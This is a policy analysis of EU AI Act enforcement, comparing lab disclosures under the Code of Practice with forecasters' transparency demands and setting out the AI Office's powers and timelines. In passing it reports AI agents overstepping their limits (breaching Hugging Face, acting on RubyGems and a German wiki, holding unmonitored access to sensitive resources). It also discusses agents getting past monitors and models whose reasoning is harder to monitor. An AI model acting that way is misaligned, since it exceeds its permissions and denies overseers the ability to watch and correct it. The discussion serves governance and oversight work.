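The position is less clear for individual models. OpenAI documents its assessments in a Model Report. It says it also publishes details at launch in other reports or in system cards, which are public documents about a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI does not describe these cards as summaries under the Code. The Code does not require that label, so its absence proves little, but a reader cannot tell which parts of a card OpenAI believes it has to publish.

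OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) contains no new promise about what the company will publish from its Model Reports. OpenAI released the statement on 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. It describes the Code as a shared framework for transparency, safety and security, but most of the practices it cites predate the Code, such as testing models before release and publishing system cards with major releases. When OpenAI signed the Code, it similarly wrote in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* that signing reinforced measures it had pioneered over several years.

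Most of the other large signatories have published safety policies too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The list also includes Meta, which refused to sign the Code, but not Mistral, which signed it.

The documents on individual models are harder to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, found major differences in scope and depth between labs. Google's Gemini 3 document had sections on safety evaluations and frontier safety, while xAI's Grok 4.1 document concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks. OpenAI's GPT-5 document had the most extensive safety sections, including tests by several outside organisations. The labs have since replaced all three models. Across 100 model cards, technical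 categories appeared more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half of the cards. Those figures show only whether a category was present, so a card with one vague sentence on biological risk could count the same as one with full results.

Anthropic has published information about unreleased models that the Code would not normally require it to share before release, even with the AI Office. Its August 2026 Risk Report discusses two internal models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic rated one of them slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The 186-page report covers three threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One is automated research and development, which Anthropic treats less formally than misalignment, the risk that a model acts against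 its developers' intentions.

Mowshowitz's post also covers lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. But the public learned of these things late. The report described the situation as of 15 July, and a month's delay matters if models are improving quickly.

The following table compares what the AI Office receives with what the Code requires in public and what two leading labs have disclosed.

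| Item in the Framework or Model Report | Must a public summary include it? | What OpenAI or Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Not expressly | OpenAI: tiers for three of the four specified risks |
| Safeguards required at each tier | Not expressly | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*: general safeguards, not set out by tier |
| When the lab will run lighter tests | Not expressly | OpenAI: two examples, neither tied to a stage of training |
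| Estimated dates for passing the highest tier | Not expressly | None in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
| Test results and current safeguards | Yes, at a high level | OpenAI: system cards |
| Why the risk is acceptable | No | Anthropic: an extended argument about misalignment |
| Plans for the next six months | No | None in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is not about particular models |
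| Use of models in AI research | No | Anthropic: automated research as one of three threats |
| Whether a model's reasoning is harder to follow | No | OpenAI: yes, for GPT-6 Astra |

The most important gap is in OpenAI's public summary, which describes what the company considers dangerous but omits when it expects to build it. The AI Office should have those dates.

The last row shows that labs sometimes publish bad news. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, as Martino Lena recounts, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI still released the model, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The card also shows that a score can depend heavily on the method behind it. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious,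 but anyone comparing Astra's score with another lab's needs to know about it. The Code's third draft would have included methods in a published summary, but the final version requires only a high-level description of results.

### What removals can hide

A published summary can make a lab's safeguards look stronger than they are, even if the lab removes material carefully and in good faith. Measure 10.2 lets labs remove material if publishing it would make a safeguard less effective. An example of an agent getting past a monitor may well qualify, since it could help others do the same. Labs have less reason to remove an example of the monitor working.

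Redactions can also be harmless. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

That sentence is useful to a reader because it comes from someone who saw what was missing. Similarly, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions in its public review. According to METR, the non-public material included five passages of text.

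Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model, but nobody has to tell the public whether the lab's public summary is fair. The AI Office is well placed to do so because it has the full report and can compare the summary with it. Without revealing a trade secret, it could state that a summary left out nothing important, or that it described a safeguard too favourably.

### What the Code adds to voluntary publication

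Little of what the public can now read can be clearly attributed to the Code. AI companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), released in October 2025, was a forerunner of the company's Risk Report, but it describes itself as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's own policy. OpenAI's summary is the clearest product of the Code, though it also serves as the framework that California's frontier AI law requires.

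*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' existing practices with the Code's safety and security measures. A later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the quality of twelve published policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. Measure 10.2 does not address this because a Framework summary has no required content, so a lab could publish an equally vague document and still argue that it had complied.

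The Code could make more of a difference for Mistral, which had no policy on METR's list, if Mistral releases a model with systemic risk. It could also matter if an established lab became more secretive. If OpenAI stopped publishing system cards and all other accounts of its tests, it would clearly breach the Code as worded in the second draft. Under the final wording, OpenAI could argue that publication was not necessary, and the AI Office would have to explain why the public needed to read information the Office had already received.

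## What do short-timeline forecasters want disclosed, and how much does the Code deliver?

Short-timeline forecasters see a serious possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive in the late 2020s. They want labs to tell the public what their most advanced models can do while those models are still inside the lab. The Code requires labs to disclose part of what these forecasters ask for to the AI Office, and much less to the public. In a few respects, such as dated forecasts of dangerous capabilities, it requires more than they asked for.

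### The demands

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which a lab automates its own research. Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, is a sceptic of heavy regulation and does not share Kokotajlo's timelines. The two disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The next month they nevertheless made four joint proposals in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which governments could require or labs could adopt voluntarily:

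- When a lab first sees that a model has reached a major new capability, as measured by the lab's own safety plan, it tells the public. It does not have to explain how it got there.
- The lab publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- The lab publishes its safety cases, which are its arguments that its models will behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe. These cover internal models, and the lab may redact them. No regulator has to approve them.
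- Employees who report extreme risks or breaches of the law receive legal protection.

Kokotajlo went further in the AI Futures Project's 2025 *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and saw a good chance that a lab would train one this decade. He wanted labs that passed certain benchmark scores to post their best internal results on a public leaderboard. He also wanted at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model a lab was still using internally. Each lab would keep an up-to-date public safety case, which its employees could criticise on social media without clearing their posts first. He was less confident in these particular policies than in the argument behind them.

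The AI Futures Project's latest plan, *AI 2040*, is far more radical. It is a recommended scenario, not a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all algorithms, code and experiments at frontier labs become public almost immediately, while model weights and some training data stay secret. Anyone can buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. To make weights harder to smuggle out, the plan lets only about one megabyte per second leave the data centres, a rate at which removing a terabyte would take nearly 12 days. The public gets a copy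 of everything that leaves.

That plan assumes that two governments have already made a deal and put auditors in each other's data centres. The EU adopted the Code for companies that are still competing with one another, so the proposals of 2024 and 2025 are a fairer standard for judging it. Kokotajlo's more immediate wishes include whistleblower protections and more AI expertise in government, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a 2026 interview.

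Ball's views on the Code itself are more mixed. In November 2024, he and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, commented on its first draft in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wanted labs to publish their Frameworks, their security standards and the goals they give their models. But to avoid duplication, they would have dropped the separate report that later became the Model Report and put its lessons into the Framework. They also wanted to protect whistleblowers who go to a government authority, but not those who publish proprietary information. Under Kokotajlo's proposal, employees could post freely about a safety case, and their posts could easily reveal proprietary information and so fall outside that protection.

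On automated AI research, Brundage and Ball were closer to the forecasters than the final Code is. The Code's first draft listed it as a systemic risk in its own right, and Brundage and Ball included it among five risks that labs could measure before release. The drafters later classified it only as a source of risk.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which Ball wrote with Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that frontier rules should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. By the time it appeared, Ball had joined the White House science office. In 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a frontier policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI has signed the Code, and it could adopt most of the proposals Ball co-wrote in TIME without waiting for a law.

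### Why the public and not only officials?

The forecasters see some value in reporting to governments. The AI Futures Project's *Only the US can make us ready for AGI* welcomed the Code as an incremental but important step and accepted that labs should not have to publish everything they tell officials. It still called the lack of public disclosure "far from ideal" and urged labs to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports and justify any redactions.

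One reason for disclosure is that outsiders can find mistakes. Kokotajlo expects that in a secret project only a few dozen people would judge whether the latest models were trustworthy. He recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project had to work out whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. He expects AI labs to face equally serious questions, with fewer calculations to settle them. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

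Outsiders have already proved useful, since independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed what its agents had done on RubyGems and the German wiki. But those researchers worked from traces on the open web, and a published safety case is much harder to check without access to the model. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* itself says direct access is much more informative than test results. Kokotajlo's lower figure, ten times a few dozen people, comes to only a few hundred, and a regulator could accredit that many without publication. Only his upper figure, which implies tens of thousands, requires something close to public access.

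Another reason for disclosure is that a few insiders should not decide for everyone. The TIME article argues that the public cannot deliberate about AI policy if even many experts do not know what labs are building. People might then support harmful laws, or do nothing when they should act. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it does not depend on short timelines. If progress is slow, good information would help voters avoid needless regulation, which is presumably why Ball could agree. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's drafters, has also called for more transparency, as quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

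However, knowing about a risk does not give anyone the power to stop it. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the important decisions, although more people would join the discussion that informs them. Disclosure would have to work through parliaments, courts, investors or customers, which takes time.

The forecasters also worry that a government could misuse information that only it has. In Kokotajlo's American example, a lab's leaders would tell the president about their project early, partly so that he would treat any later whistleblower as a traitor. This concern applies less to the Commission, which receives documents rather than models and controls none of the leading labs, so it could hardly use a Model Report to seize power.

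A milder version does apply. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* asks how the public could tell whether a company's accusation of bias against a regulator is true. If the AI Office restricted an American model because of something in a confidential report, and the company alleged bias, outsiders would have little basis for deciding who was right.

How urgent this is depends on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that labs typically had a new frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected the secrecy to last longer once AI could do their research. METR's average gap between the best internal and public models was about two months in early 2026, which is below his range but does not measure the delay before an announcement. Anthropic also wrote publicly about two internal models that August. Labs have so far been more open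 than Kokotajlo feared, but mostly by choice. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

### What could go wrong with disclosure?

The most obvious drawback of disclosure is that rivals learn from it. To limit this, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that labs disclose that they had reached a capability but not how. They also suggested that the US government's AI Safety Institute could announce it without naming the lab. That would provide little anonymity, since only a handful of labs could plausibly have got there first. Rivals would also benefit even without learning the method, because a company that knows a capability is possible can invest in it with more confidence.

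Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, give a better answer in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They argue that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends, and that the public interest in how far a lab has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They make an exception for some breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about. This reasoning works well for test scores and measures of automation, but less well for the algorithms themselves.

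The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates how many algorithms would leak under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% |
| Auditors inside a secure site publish redacted reports, and researchers come and go | About 47% |
| Researchers and auditors cannot leave the site or send information out | About 14% |

On these figures, full openness would add only 20 percentage points to what would leak from a site that researchers could leave. The plan calls the figures very rough and acknowledges that it was not written by security experts. The figures also do not show how quickly rivals would get the algorithms, which matters because most of an algorithm's value may come from a lead of a few months.

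Disclosure could also speed up the race. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he now thinks that rivals will race almost as hard as they can anyway and that the Chinese government will find out through spying. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He is probably right about China but too quick to dismiss the effect on other companies. A smaller American lab has no intelligence service and might learn of a rival's breakthrough only from the announcement. News that a lab had automated its research could also attract more investment to its competitors.

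*Racing to Ruin*, a game theory paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, suggests that more transparency can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. It models two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm can stop, but neither knows whether the other is rational enough to stop in return. If they trust each other too little, they race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or never.

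If each firm learns sooner what the other is doing, stopping first becomes more attractive because a rational rival will respond sooner. But each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, the temptation to wait can destroy an agreement to stop early, and only very fast detection restores it. Unlike the firms in the model, real labs do not know the risk precisely, so this result is a warning and not a forecast. The Code largely avoids the problem because labs send their reports to the AI Office and not to each other, but it also does little to help them trust one another.

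Publishing some details would help criminals or hostile states, so all the proposals allow some secrecy. Even total research transparency keeps model weights secret. Security is the hardest case. Under the Code, a lab tells the AI Office which attackers its defences should stop and how those defences work, and publishing all of that could help a thief. Brundage and Ball wanted labs to publish only the standards they apply, in the hope that labs would compete to raise those standards.

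Good security can increase secrecy. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, supports many of the forecasters' aims but is unsure about data centres that can withstand attacks by states. These would protect model weights but might also leave outsiders knowing less about AI progress and make a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, more likely. If labs become harder to spy on, other governments will depend more on what the labs deliberately disclose.

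The most difficult objection to public disclosure is that labs would be less frank in public than with a regulator. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* acknowledges a version of this, which it calls "safety theater". A lab that could not hide embarrassing results might avoid research likely to produce them, such as tests of whether its models misbehave. The Code partly addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations whether or not a lab likes the results. If labs had to run specified tests and publish the scores, they would find it harder to avoid bad news. That requirement would help less with forecasts and research plans, which a lab can keep vague.

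### How the Code compares

The table covers the main proposals from 2024 and 2025, along with the most ambitious one from 2026.

| Demand | What the Code sends to Brussels | What it makes public | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when an internal model reaches a major new capability | Estimated dates in the Framework; test results at release | Nothing at the time | Prompt notice to anyone |
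| A public leaderboard of internal test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, for released models | High-level results, if a summary is necessary | Regular scores for internal models |
| The goals and principles of each model | The model specification and system prompt | Nothing expressly | Publication of either |
| Safety cases for internal models | A detailed justification for each released model | High-level results and safeguards, if a summary is necessary | A separate safety case for a model the lab never releases; public comment |
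| Access for 10,000 outside researchers | Available reports from outside evaluators | Criteria for choosing evaluators after release | Access on that scale, or to every internal model |
| Whistleblower protection | No specific report | Nothing | A firm ban on retaliation, which the Code lists only as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Open algorithms, code and experiments | A high-level description of design and training; more on request | Nothing expressly | Continuous access for anyone |

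The Code goes further than the forecasters did by asking labs to estimate when they will reach dangerous capabilities. Neither the TIME article nor Kokotajlo's 2025 essay would require such estimates. Total research transparency would help outsiders make better predictions, but it would not oblige a lab's managers to state theirs. The AI Futures Project called the estimates "a big deal" for EU officials' awareness. It overstated the requirement by describing them as necessarily quantitative and well supported, since the Code does not demand that much precision.

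The Code also provides more evidence than a leaderboard, which shows only scores. The AI Office gets sample transcripts and a description of each test as well. It also gets detailed security information, which none of the earlier proposals included. The project even defended the grace period for full Model Reports, arguing that labs rushing to release a model would otherwise press their safety teams to write the reports hastily.

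The largest shortfall is the lack of notice about internal milestones. Suppose Northlight's lighter tests show on 2 November 2026 that N4 has reached a new tier in its Framework. Under the TIME proposal, Northlight would tell the public then. Under the Code, it would normally report the result to the AI Office when it releases N4 on 19 January 2027, and might publish a short summary later. The AI Futures Project identified the same weakness and noted that officials might detect a secret model only by piecing together indirect evidence, including the lab's own forecasts.

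The TIME proposal lets each lab's safety plan define what counts as a major capability, so a lab whose plan has no tier for AI research could automate that research without triggering a notice. Kokotajlo's leaderboard is better in this respect because it would show scores rising even if they crossed no official threshold.

The Code is stronger on researcher access than its public summaries suggest. Measure 3.5, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, requires labs to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after release. This access covers the version with the fewest safeguards and, if available, the model's written reasoning. Labs may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as those on privacy and security. This could produce much of the outside criticism Kokotajlo wants, but only after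 release.

### Options between secrecy and publication

Fist and colleagues want Congress to require labs to publish their risk management frameworks and the principles their models follow. Incident reports would go to the government. Labs would voluntarily share the science of AI progress and how far they had automated their research. Keeping this sharing voluntary protects trade secrets, but it also lets labs withhold the best evidence of a fast gain in capability.

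Two American bills they discuss would deal with internal models more directly than the Code does. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce summarising catastrophic risks from a lab's internal use of its models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. Neither bill would make these reports public, but a lab could not avoid filing them by choosing not to release its best model.

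Other proposals would have labs share information with selected outsiders. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt and Brass) proposes that labs report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) offers a framework that labs could use for both public documents and private reports to regulators, and considers how to reduce the risks of each kind of disclosure.

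The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also considers sharing information with academics and rival labs without publishing it. Rivals would have the skill and the motive to point out reckless behaviour, but they would share an interest in resisting industry-wide rules. A government might also choose the wrong academics. In the EU, the simplest version would give more members of the Scientific Panel routine access to Model Reports.

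Letting outsiders see secrets but requiring them to get permission before publishing has a drawback. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post by someone who had just run a public review of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. As a modest safeguard, Brundage and Ball suggested that the AI Office publish how often it allowed redactions and why. The final Code does not require this, though the figures would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether labs were abusing the right to redact.

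Delaying disclosure could protect a lab's lead while still informing the public. The Code already lets a lab delay publication of outside evaluators' findings about a released model, but normally for no more than 30 business days after the lab learns of them. None of the forecasters proposes the same limit for internal milestones, but it would work well there. If N4 reached its new tier on 2 November, the limit would require the lab to tell the public by about 14 December, five weeks before the model's release. Six weeks could be a long time if AI were rapidly improving itself, so officials would still need to know immediately.

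Elected representatives could also see the information in confidence. Marsh proposes a small joint committee of the US Congress with its own expert staff and the power to demand confidential material from labs. He favours Congress partly because its members hold varied views, which makes it harder for a few people to control what happens. A similar committee in the European Parliament could ask whether the AI Office had acted on a lab's warning, even if the warning stayed secret.

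## Can the AI Office compel answers, and did its powers come in time?

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from a lab, test its models, require changes, take a model off the EU market and fine the company. So far it is known to have used only the power to demand documents. A fine would probably take about two years, which is longer than the gap between the automation of programming and superintelligence in the fastest forecasts. Officials could restrict a model within months, or within weeks in an emergency, but only if they already had good evidence against it.

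### The escalation ladder

In its published answers, the European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with labs and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Those powers become more severe from one article of the Act to the next.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance, or the Scientific Panel needs it for a task | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
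| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model and demand access to it |
| Measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Require compliance or mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

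EU competition law and the Digital Services Act distinguish between simple requests and requests made by formal decision. A company can ignore a simple request without penalty, though it can be fined for a false reply, but it must answer a request made by formal decision. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, does not make this distinction. The AI Office nevertheless headed its first requests "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

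The Act's wording partly supports this two-step practice. A request must warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but it need not mention fines for not answering. But *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to comply with "a request", so the Commission could argue that one ignored request is enough. Sending a second is safer in court and takes only a few more weeks.

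Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, for giving the AI Office a false answer, failing to supply information or access, and breaching the safety rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to supply information or access, but the Act uses those figures for misleading national authorities. Under the lower ceiling, a lab might find it cheaper to hide a problem than to admit one.

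A formal request can also fill gaps in a vague Model Report. Suppose Northlight writes only that it uses N4 "to assist our researchers". The AI Office could ask what share of training experiments AI agents ran last quarter without human changes. Northlight would then have to give a figure, explain why it had none, or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. Its lawyers might object that the Commission may request only what it needs to assess compliance. That objection would be weak, because Northlight must assess the risk of losing control of its models and the figure is relevant to that risk, but it could delay the answer.

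Delay is fairly cheap for the lab, at least as the Act is written. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in explaining how to set amounts, but it expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments for each day a platform fails to comply.

### Testing a model and taking it off the market

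The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. To evaluate a model for compliance, it must also have requested information and found the response insufficient. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text, this second condition does not apply when the Office investigates a systemic risk, so officials with a serious worry could skip the requests.

Under its July 2026 regulation on these proceedings, the European Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access the lab gives its own employees. The Commission can make the lab switch off logging so the lab cannot see which dangerous abilities officials are looking for. It demands access by a formal decision that sets the deadline, and there is no equivalent of the simple request.

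Some of the corrective measures also require an evaluation. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission require a lab to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can order compliance without an evaluation, but that provision names only Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, and not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a lab did an inadequate risk assessment, the Commission could fine it or restrict the model, but the Act gives it no express power to order a better assessment without evaluating the model first.

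A lab can end the case sooner by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the lab breaches the commitments, if the decision to accept them was based on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

The Commission's fastest power comes from the July regulation. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. A lab might challenge this power because the articles the regulation is based on authorise rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but do not mention emergency bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

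Fines are large enough to matter to any leading lab. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. Christoph estimates that the limit for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

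### The three dates

Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission confirms that providers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU's simplification law of 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, did not change any of the three dates. It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before enforcement began, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delays other parts of the Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

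The year without enforcement hindered disclosure. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information. The larger providers also hesitated to share the summary of training data, which the Act already required them to publish.

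The 2027 date for older models could also delay compliance for newer versions. The Commission counts later improvements to a base model as part of the same lifecycle, so a lab still improving a model it first released before August 2025 could claim another year's grace for the improved version. That argument would be strained if the new version were far more capable than the original, but Wilson Sonsini advises companies to document which of their models they think the rules already cover.

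### What the AI Office has done so far

The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, 22 days after the powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them but did not name the companies. She said others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The questions covered:

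- how labs protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It wrote to those that had not published their training-data summary or had ignored informal questions, so the move from dialogue to formal requests largely followed the process the Commission had described.

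The August questions were mostly about safeguards, which labs should be able to describe from existing documents. None of the published subjects was the speed of AI research. Safeguards were a sensible place for a new regulator to start, but officials would learn little from the answers about how quickly capabilities were growing.

In October the inquiry narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic. By the 12th, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) was reporting that the Commission wanted answers from both companies about the risks of their models after the summer's breaches. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation.

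By then, officials were also asking broader questions outside their formal requests. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Uuk reports that in mid-November the AI Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders. Automated research was thus on the AI Office's agenda, although it is not among the known subjects of its formal requests.

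Later in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked about the number of incidents, the reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, and the changes each company had since made to its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The question about monitoring is the most useful for early warning, because a lab might know that its models' reasoning was becoming unreadable long before any harm occurred.

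In an open letter described by Uuk, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the requests with every enforcement measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both labs could open that month or in January. The Commission had announced none by 6 December, when Stanciuc wrote about the report. That was four and a half months after OpenAI admitted that its models had breached Hugging Face.

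Proceedings would face a timing problem as well as the dispute over the Act's research exemption. Both labs disclosed their breaches in July, before the Commission had the power to fine them. As signatories, they could also cite the leniency the Commission had promised for the first year. They would therefore have grounds to challenge a fine for the breaches themselves. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found weaknesses that had continued after 2 August, or if either lab had answered its requests misleadingly.

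### How long could a case take?

The Act sets no deadline for deciding a case. The July regulation gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The main fixed delays give the company time to respond. A lab must have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before it is fined. For other measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, providers have the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety. These normally include ten working days to respond, which the authority can shorten in an emergency.

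Suppose Northlight's January 2027 Model Report on N4 frankly forecasts a 50% chance that N5 will pass the lab's highest AI research tier by July. AI Office staff are alarmed, and they escalate through the Office's powers one step at a time.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Simple request for information, with four weeks to answer |
| 15 March | Second request, after two weeks spent studying an incomplete answer |
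| 5 April | Second answer also falls short; the AI Office consults the Board |
| 3 May | Decision demanding access to N4 within two weeks |
| 17 May | Evaluation begins and lasts 20 business days |
| 14 June | Officials report a serious concern; Northlight has ten working days to respond |
| 5 July | The Commission requires mitigation or restricts N4 |

This takes five months if officials work quickly and the lab never refuses access. By then, there is an even chance that N5 has passed the tier that caused the alarm. If the AI Office went straight to an evaluation of systemic risk and spent four weeks consulting the Board, it could finish about nine weeks earlier. The Commission could act within weeks by using interim measures, but it would need evidence of an infringement, and a frank forecast of rapid progress is not an infringement.

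A fine would take much longer. The best guide is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases quickly but fined nobody in the first year. It sent the social media platform X a first request in October 2023, although that request concerned different failings from those it eventually punished. It opened proceedings against X that December, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a €120 million fine in December 2025, almost two years after proceedings opened.

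At the same pace, proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic that opened in December 2026 would end in a fine around the end of 2028. They could easily take longer, because the law is untested, how far it covers research is disputed, and the AI Office has fewer staff than the team that enforces the platform rules. However, the facts may be simpler, since both labs have admitted the breaches.

A threat from the Commission can change a company's conduct faster than a penalty would. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over a TikTok feature that paid users to watch videos, and threatened to suspend it. TikTok withdrew the feature within two days, and the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw it binding 105 days after opening the case. But the feature was minor. A lab asked to withdraw its best model would lose far more and would have a stronger reason to sue, though a lawsuit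 would not by itself suspend the Commission's decision.

### Is that fast enough?

In "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, progress accelerates once AI can do a lab's programming. The forecast behind the scenario gives these dates:

| Milestone | Date | Time since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, which matches the best human programmers at much greater speed | March 2027 | |
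| Superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 5 months |
| AI researcher far better than any human | November 2027 | 3 months |
| Superintelligence, far better than any human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 1 month |

On this schedule, the AI Office would have had its powers for seven months when the first milestone arrived, long enough to send requests and perhaps complete one evaluation. After that, Northlight's five-month case would take as long as the gap between the first two milestones and longer than either of the later gaps. A fine that took as long as the one in the X case would arrive well after superintelligence, too late to have much effect on the danger.

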